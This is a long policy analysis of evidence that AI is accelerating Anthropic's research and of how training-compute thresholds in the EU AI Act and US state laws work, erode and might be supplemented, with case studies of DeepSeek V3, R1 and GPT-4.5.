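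METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress that is now 1.9 times the old pace would be about 1.2 times without AI, and AI alone would raise it to about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. But the July policy, as Cotra describes it, only requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy. She concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already.

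Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (again two versions of one model) and decided that the threshold still didn't apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's other main risk decisions but objected to this one, citing METR's estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such examples show that AI is useful for engineering, but they don't measure how much faster the company's models are improving.

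The estimate is 1.9 and its interval extends well above 2, so it would be hard to justify concluding that the threshold clearly hasn't been crossed. The company intended the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress became extreme. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

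### A better method or a bigger model?

The AECI trend tracks capability over time and doesn't adjust for training compute. If Anthropic suddenly trained a much larger model with its existing methods, the trend would bend upward just as it would after a research breakthrough. The four reasons Anthropic gave in April concern AI's role in its research and don't include a comparison of Mythos Preview's training compute with that of earlier models.

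The figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much extra compute could have produced the bend. On their scale, frontier capability rose 0.55 a year, so the five months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend correspond to about 0.23. Dividing by their average gain from compute, 0.168, gives 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4. A model trained with about four times as much compute as the trend predicted would therefore have matched Mythos Preview's capability with no unusual improvement in method. The lowest and highest values from Meta's model families give a range of about 3 to 7 times. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's usual progress came from the same mix of compute and methods as the industry's.

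Developers can increase compute fourfold in one step by moving to a larger class of model. Soon after the release of Mythos Preview, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Leaked material had described a new tier of Anthropic models larger than Opus.

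The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7. Anthropic released them within days of each other and presumably had many of the same methods available for both, yet they were 4.8 points apart, or about four months of progress at the old pace. Size is an obvious possible cause of the gap. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on an older base model that lacked the newest methods.

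The available compute estimate suggests otherwise. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview used about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. That would be close to the industry's long-term trend for the largest training runs. Even if this guess is right, the model could still be far above Anthropic's own trend.

Later models provide a better test, because a one-time increase in size should raise the trend line once, after which progress continues at the old rate. Adding a jump of 5.8 points to a normal year's 13.6 would make that year's progress about 1.4 times the usual amount, not 1.9. METR, which reviewed internal data on training compute, also says it is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A larger model alone is therefore unlikely to account for all of the acceleration in 2026.

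It could still account for part of it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI coding tool to redraw METR's published graph in several ways. A sudden jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the model to start influencing research raised the ratio to 1.69. When two fitted lines have to meet, part of any jump shows up as a steeper slope, so a method that allows both a jump and a new slope will often find less acceleration. But there are too few models to tell which description is right.

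dprkay also questioned what METR's statement about compute rules out. It might mean that compute wasn't growing faster over the whole period, which would still leave room for a jump at one model. Mythos Preview could have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less than that trend would predict. In that case, Opus 4.7 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, and its place on the old line would say little about whether the company was speeding up.

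Even if better methods produced the extra capability, AI may not have discovered them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

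This would fit METR's finding of only a 1.4-fold speedup across all developers, since catching up would speed up one company's own progress more than the shared frontier. METR says the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The catch-up argument is strongest for late 2025, a period in which METR thinks factors other than AI were also important. It explains less well why the fast pace continued a year later, although OpenAI's faster pace also lasted.

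If Anthropic published the training compute behind each AECI score, outsiders could plot capability against compute and see how much of the bend remained. If Mythos Preview used four times the expected compute, its apparent breakthrough would mostly disappear. If it used about as much as the trend predicted, the gain must have come from better methods, better data or something the compute figure omitted. The figures would need to list pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for teacher models separately. Without that breakdown, a later model's gains from learning from Mythos Preview could be mistaken for an independent improvement in method.

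Compute figures wouldn't show whether AI or people found the better methods. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause of the acceleration, and one of them called it the biggest. Separating AI's contribution from that of new hires would require records of staff numbers, experiment compute and how individual advances came about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted evidence may include much of this information.

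Anthropic could answer the question about size without revealing total training compute by publishing each model's compute as a multiple of its predecessor's. If it said, for example, that Mythos Preview used three times as much compute as Opus 4.6, competitors would learn little about how to build the model, but outsiders could estimate how much of the bend came from scale.

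## Should laws keep using training compute thresholds?

Companies choose their own triggers for safety tests and can change them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have, but a law needs a rule that developers can check in advance and a regulator can enforce. The European Union and three US states use a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. Because the threshold doesn't adjust for efficiency, a developer with better methods can train a more capable model and stay below it.

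### What each threshold triggers

The first compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), developers of these models had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

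The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The guidelines also add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the developer of a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally has to meet basic documentation and copyright requirements.

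A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission assesses what the model can do.

California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two levels of duties. Any developer that exceeds the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. "Catastrophic"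 means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. It also requires large developers to register, and only they face its civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

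| Law | Line | Deadline for reporting critical incidents | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Not a fixed number of days in the guidelines | None, since all duties depend on the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 15 days | Safety framework, risk summaries | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 72 hours | The same, plus registration | January 2027 |
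| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 72 hours | The same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Illinois deadline comes from a version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals pending in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version varied duties by developer size and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according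 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The current proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. Whichever proposal moves forward will need a workable definition of "advanced", and the states' 10^26 threshold is an obvious candidate.

### What counts toward the total

All four laws count the compute a developer uses for its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the EU threshold by pretraining with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adding another 2 × 10^24 later.

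Laws differ on when a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties. In the EU, it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The current California and New York laws apply to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model is probably exempt.

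The one-third rule deliberately sets a high threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning won't reach. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which far less compute quickly changed what a model could do. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at math with about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If another company had done that training, it would have stayed below the one-third limit.

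The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly available. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The developer doesn't have to count compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, run failed experiments or safety tests, or train separate models that grade the main model's answers. The state laws' counting rules don't mention synthetic data or distillation.

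Whether the law covers a model can depend on whether its teacher's training compute counts. Microsoft's Phi-4 took roughly 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP including its synthetic data, about a tenth of the EU threshold. If Microsoft also had to count all of GPT-4o's training, assumed earlier to be 10^25 FLOP, the total would be just above the threshold.

New York originally tried to cover such models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the 2025 bill applied to any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says an amendment removed this clause and aligned the definition with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the governor had criticized the bill for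 imposing broad obligations without enough specificity. A distillation clause would be hard to enforce because a regulator has to prove where training data came from, but removing it left a large gap in the law.

The Commission also accepts a 30% error in a developer's estimate. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25. This error matters little compared with the differences in efficiency between ordinary models of the same age.

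### Why use compute as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then choose safeguards based on later tests. Compute suits this role partly because developers have to reserve chips and plan the run months ahead, so they know the approximate total before training starts, while tests can only be run once there is a model. Applying the threshold before training gives regulators time to prepare and lets duties such as protection against theft begin before the model exists.

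Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At a more realistic 35% of full speed, a developer would need about 11,600 of these chips for three months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company that rents out that many chips knows who uses them and for how long. This check is weaker for developers that own their data centers, because there may be no independent supplier to ask.

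A compute threshold also spares small developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialized chips. Most universities, small companies and individual researchers therefore stay well below the threshold and don't have to prove their models are harmless.

The same article adds that large models are worth examining before anyone has found a danger in them, because some abilities appear abruptly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other researchers attribute such jumps to scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But many tasks require a correct answer, so the jump can matter in practice even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

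### The case against

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the case against compute thresholds in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her arguments to policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in which models the law covers.

The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to capability. Cleaner data, distillation, better architectures and access to tools can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Cohere notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and that its own Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These examples compare parameter counts rather than compute, and Meta used an unusually large amount of training data for a model of Llama 3 8B's size. They also compare newer models with older ones,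 so they are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated but weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish between models released at the same time.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but argue that a first filter doesn't have to be precise. Their argument holds for harmless models above the threshold, since later tests can clear them, but is weaker for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test.

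Hooker and Cohere also argue that capability is a poor guide to risk, because risk depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute and would reserve the threshold for large-scale harms from general-purpose models. Capability matters for those harms because a more capable model can do more damage and more people will rely on it.

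Cohere complained that nobody had defined how to count FLOP. The Commission's guidelines have since answered much of this for the EU, but American developers still have little detail. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method hardly mattered when compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added around 1%. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. That advice is now out of date because reinforcement learning can take a substantial share of a model's training compute, so lawmakers were right to count it.

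Another concern is that developers will try to stay just below the threshold instead of reducing risk. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer that cuts its training compute will generally get a weaker and therefore less risky model. This is true if the developer changes nothing else. But it can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or let its model reason for longer when answering, and neither the compute used to train the stronger model nor the extra inference compute counts toward the threshold. Both methods were much less important when Heim and Koessler wrote.

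In 2024, Cohere also thought that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so laws based on thresholds would miss present dangers. Several models have since crossed even the higher US threshold, and the concern is now partly that regulators may soon have too many models to examine.

### How a fixed line erodes

Hooker warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. How quickly depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls:

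compute needed after t years = original compute / (yearly fall)^t

Estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. The table starts with an ability that first required exactly 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line.

| Years later | Falling 3x a year | Falling 6x a year | Falling 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
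| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 10^22 |

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that now takes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold, will take only 11% of that in two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the ability will take less than 3%. At a factor of 10, it will take 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

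An ability that first appears well above the line stays covered for longer. The time until a developer could reproduce it below the line is

years = log(compute first needed / threshold) / log(yearly fall)

A dangerous ability might first appear in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview's training compute. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, another developer could reproduce the ability below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years, or after 1.3 years if it improves 6x a year. The EU's lower threshold would cover the ability for twice as long, 4.2 years at 3x and 2.6 years at 6x. If efficiency at modest amounts of compute improves only 2x a year, as some evidence suggests, the American threshold would cover it for 3.3 years.

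These figures give the earliest date on which a model with the ability could fall below the law's compute threshold. Many models with the same ability will still be above it, because most developers will use the compute they save to train something more capable. A company that wants to keep up with the frontier has little reason to stop at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold's declining coverage matters most for developers behind the frontier, including some that publish their models' parameters.

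Whether erosion is a failure also depends on what the threshold is for. In the EU, "high-impact capabilities" means those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says explicitly that this level is not fixed. An ability that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer qualify, so a model that has it can fall below the compute threshold without defeating the law's purpose.

The American laws define the harm in absolute terms. A model that can give expert help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people is just as dangerous if it was trained with less compute. Each year, however, the laws' compute thresholds cover fewer of the models capable of causing such harm. California's legislature seems to have seen the problem. In its findings for SB 53, it stated that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation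 might then be necessary.

### More models above the line

Larger budgets push more models above a fixed threshold, even as better methods let some capable models stay below it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That projection implies growth of nearly 90% a year from 2027 to 2030. The law firm's figures are second-hand, and even the current count is uncertain because developers are secretive.

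More models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. If training compute grows 5x a year, developers reach the EU threshold about 17 months before the American one. At that rate, the number of models above the EU threshold today should be similar to the number above the American threshold in the spring of 2028. Under the projection, that number would be 30 or more.

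Having more models above the threshold wouldn't necessarily overwhelm regulators, because many of the models will come from the same few companies and can share a safety framework. The work each extra model adds also depends on what the law requires, since reading a notification takes much less time than checking a full risk assessment. But if the threshold keeps including models well behind the frontier, regulators will spend more of their time on models that pose little new risk.

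Changing the threshold to fix one of the two problems makes the other worse. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the largest training run starts at 10^26. Over the next two years, the largest run grows 5x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year. The regulator could keep the threshold unchanged, lower it to match the efficiency gains, or raise it to match the growth of the largest run.

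| Policy | Line after two years | Line as a share of the largest run | Effective compute of the most capable exempt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10^25 | 0.4% | 9 × 10^25 |
| Lower 3x a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.04% | 10^25 |
| Raise 5x a year | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10% | 2.25 × 10^27 |

The last column is the threshold multiplied by the ninefold efficiency gain. It shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start, using the methods of that time, to build a model as capable as the best one that falls below the threshold two years later.

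Lowering the threshold keeps exempt models at the original level of capability, but it soon covers developers with very modest budgets. After a third year, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what Meta used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most of the newly covered companies would be ones the threshold was meant to exempt. A developer that uses 10^23 FLOP today and increases its compute 5x a year would reach a fixed threshold in 2.9 years, but a falling one in 1.7.

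Raising the threshold keeps attention on the leading companies, and fewer companies have to comply. But it exempts models equivalent to ones that would have needed 225 times the original threshold. Heim and Koessler still see good reasons to raise it in some circumstances, for example if tests show that models just above the threshold pose little risk. They also suggest considering how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks, so an efficiency estimate alone can't determine where the threshold should be. If hospitals and power companies improve their defenses, for example, regulators could reasonably exempt more capable models.

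### What would other triggers catch?

Each alternative would bring in some models that a fixed line misses, and let others go.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | Large training runs, before they begin | Efficient or distilled models trained with less compute |
| A share of the largest current run | The developers spending most on training at any given time | Followers that reproduce older but still dangerous abilities |
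| Capability score | Capable models, however their developers made them | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Developer revenue | Established companies | Well-funded startups with few sales, and nonprofits |
| Research spending | Companies with the means to find better methods | Cheap copies of other companies' models |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models fairly stable, but one company's run could change whether its competitors are covered. Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26. If a company then trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27, which could exempt all of its competitors even though their models are no safer. Averaging the largest runs of several companies would reduce this effect.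 Developers would also need to know the threshold in advance, so a regulator would have to collect confidential compute figures and publish the threshold, perhaps once a year.

A capability score fits the purpose of these laws best because it would reflect gains from better data, distillation and reasoning without anyone having to identify the cause. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests, direct estimates of risk, and effective compute are better proxies for risk than training compute, but consider these measures too hard to obtain, or available too late, to serve as a first filter. A law that relied only on test scores would impose no duties until after training, and would give developers who wanted to avoid those duties a reason to test their models badly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the test setup can affect a score.

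Forecasts could solve part of the timing problem. When a developer contests its classification in the EU, the Commission already accepts predicted benchmark scores based on scaling laws. The best published forecasts are fairly accurate, but they don't cover the training that follows the main run. They could support a decision about a model near the threshold, but they couldn't yet replace the threshold for all developers.

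Revenue is already a second condition in all three state laws. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the revenue limit in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits. Revenue is easy to verify, and the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so it's harder to avoid the limit by creating a small subsidiary. But a startup could raise billions of dollars and train a model with 10^26 FLOP before it has any customers. It would have to publish basic information and report incidents, though it wouldn't need a safety framework.

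A spending threshold would cover that startup. New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A threshold based on all research spending would also count the experiments that produce better methods, and it could cover companies that never release their most important models. But research spending gives no information about a particular model, and a company can spend heavily on AI that poses no catastrophic risk. It therefore works better as a condition for company-wide duties, such as having a safety framework, than for deciding which models to test.

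Dollar limits also drift. New York's original definition covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost more than $100 million. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 35% of that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 80 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost less than $1.25, a model just above the compute line would have fallen outside the law. Cheaper chips would therefore have raised the effective threshold without the legislature deciding to raise it.

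### Who can change the line?

The EU gives its regulator the most room to correct mistakes. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks through binding measures called delegated acts, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results and the number of users.

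The Commission had not used its power to amend the threshold when it published its guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines describe the original threshold and the rule for modified models as the only grounds for notification. The Commission also could not yet have designated a model, because that part of the Act took effect on 2 August 2025.

Designation could be slow for unusually capable models trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. Their developers don't have to notify the Commission, so someone else has to spot how capable the models are. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, people may have made thousands of copies by then. Designation is better suited to models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can still add safeguards.

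The US states have less flexible arrangements. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The department must favor definitions that are simple, can be applied by developers before training, and can be verified by outsiders. Compute meets these criteria much better than capability tests do, so the department may find it easier to recommend changing the 10^26 threshold than to recommend a better trigger. New York's regulator must start publishing recommendations in 2028.

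The Institute for Law & AI's article sensibly recommends that every compute threshold come with a way to update it, but the two-year example above shows that updating isn't enough. Laws should keep compute as the first filter, since nothing else identifies a large training run so early or so cheaply, but they should also add a second trigger for capable models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used.

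One way to do this would be to set a lower threshold with much lighter duties. The law could require developers that used more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model to run a short set of standard tests for dangerous abilities before release and send the results to the regulator. Only models that scored above a set level would face the full requirements. This would cover many more companies, including some small ones, but most would only have to run the tests and report the results. The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek V3, which was below the EU threshold. It would also have covered Phi-4, but only narrowly, and only if Microsoft counted the compute for its synthetic data.

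Some distilled models would still be exempt, because a developer can train one with less than 10^24 FLOP. A revised version of New York's abandoned clause could cover them by requiring the same tests of any company that knowingly trains a general-purpose model on a frontier model's outputs and spends more than a modest amount on compute. Companies could lie about where their data came from, but frontier developers can sometimes detect large-scale copying of their models' outputs and report it.

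## Which measure would have flagged past surprises?

A second legal trigger is worth adding only if it catches models that a compute threshold misses. Several AI releases between December 2024 and August 2025 surprised markets, the public or their own developers. This section uses those releases to compare a compute threshold, an absolute capability score and a residual.

The capability scores below are ECI values from an Epoch AI table that covers models up to May 2026. The index did not exist when the first of these models came out, so an assessor at the time would have relied on individual benchmarks. The compute figures for closed models are rough estimates.

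### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) disclosed both numbers that the rule of six requires, so an assessor could have calculated the training compute that day:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states' threshold, so neither would have flagged it even if the laws had been in force. V3's ECI was 133, just behind the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134) but ten points behind OpenAI's o1 (143).

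R1, which DeepSeek made by adding reinforcement learning to V3, followed on 20 January 2025 and scored 140. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens of attempted answers in the main stage of that training. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time. DeepSeek didn't publish the number of questions in each training step, so the true figure could be half as large. R1 was still far below the EU threshold but within three points of o1, and a capability test would have flagged it.

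The public reacted the following week. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Much of the excitement was about DeepSeek's training cost of $5.576 million. That figure is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, and DeepSeek's report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was hiding its real costs, as some people suspected. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported could have done the training in 55 days at only about 23% of their peak speed.

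Most of the efficiency was already present in V3, which had been public for almost a month. DeepSeek had described two of V3's main design ideas in its V2 paper in mid-2024, so an assessor who followed training methods would have had about six months' notice.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He runs a competitor and was defending limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play the model down, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

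He assumed that costs fall about 4x a year, so a model that matched year-old American models should cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he counted as another factor of 2, so a cost about eight times lower would be normal. Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

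The extra factor of 2 is the weak step. V3 scores three ECI points higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and Anthropic found Sonnet much better at practical coding. Epoch AI estimates that training Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times as much as V3, but labels the estimate speculative. If the two models are equally capable and a year of progress explains a factor of 4, the remaining factor of 2 is well within the ordinary 4.3-fold spread among models of the same age.

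Comparing V3 with models from the same half-year avoids having to assume a rate of progress, but it requires knowing how many ECI points extra compute is worth. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 32 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and scored 13.5 points higher, which is about 9 points for each tenfold increase. Llama 3.1 405B also used 11.5 times as much compute as V3 and scored 4.1 points lower. Those 4.1 points are worth another factor of 10^(4.1/9), or about 2.8, so V3 looks about 33 times as efficient. The same calculation for five models gives:

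| Compared with | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | V3's apparent efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 | 33x |
| Mistral Large 2 (updated) | November 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 128.9 | 19x |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.8 | 16x |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 127.5 | 9x |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.4 | 6x |

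The geometric mean is 14x. If efficiency varies as much on the ECI as Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, 14x is 1.8 standard deviations and falls slightly below the 18x minimum for calling a model unusual. But the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline, since an assessor would have reported a breakthrough after comparing the model only with Llama 3.1 405B and found nothing remarkable after comparing it only with Qwen2.5.

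Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* uses the Llama comparison and still concludes that V3's improvement was not highly unusual, because the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3x a year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen only 1.6-fold in the five months between the two releases. The conclusion is easier to defend if Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient, as Shah argued. V3 was about 40 times as efficient as the original GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. That is about 8x a year, between the central estimates of 6x and 10x for the whole field.

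Amodei was therefore broadly right. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend but didn't break it, and some of its lead may have come from using the outputs of other companies' models. Epoch AI even estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Amodei thought the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

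V3's efficiency was a better guide to the following year's models than its modest score. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A month later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148, within two points of GPT-5. Its estimated training compute, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, was still below the EU threshold.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, over 100 times R1's, yet it scored 138. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 142 with less than a tenth of the compute. In *Where have the really big AI models gone*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an Anthropic model from the previous autumn, and considered this "a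 big disaster".

Whether GPT-4.5 underperformed for its training compute depends on the baseline. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above it. GPT-4.5's ECI score is also close to what its compute would predict. It used about 18 times the compute of GPT-4, which at 9 points for each tenfold increase should add 11 points to GPT-4's 126. That predicts a score of 137, almost exactly what GPT-4.5 got.

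But GPT-4 was nearly two years old when GPT-4.5 came out. If methods improved 3x a year over that time, the prediction rises to about 146, and GPT-4.5 falls 8 points short. The extra compute seems to have helped as much as expected, with little added gain from better methods.

Mertens and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 underperformed, but they assumed a training compute of 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate. They estimated its model-specific effect to be 1.3 log-odds below that of Llama 2 70B. With Epoch AI's compute estimate and the same slope, the gap would shrink to about 0.5.

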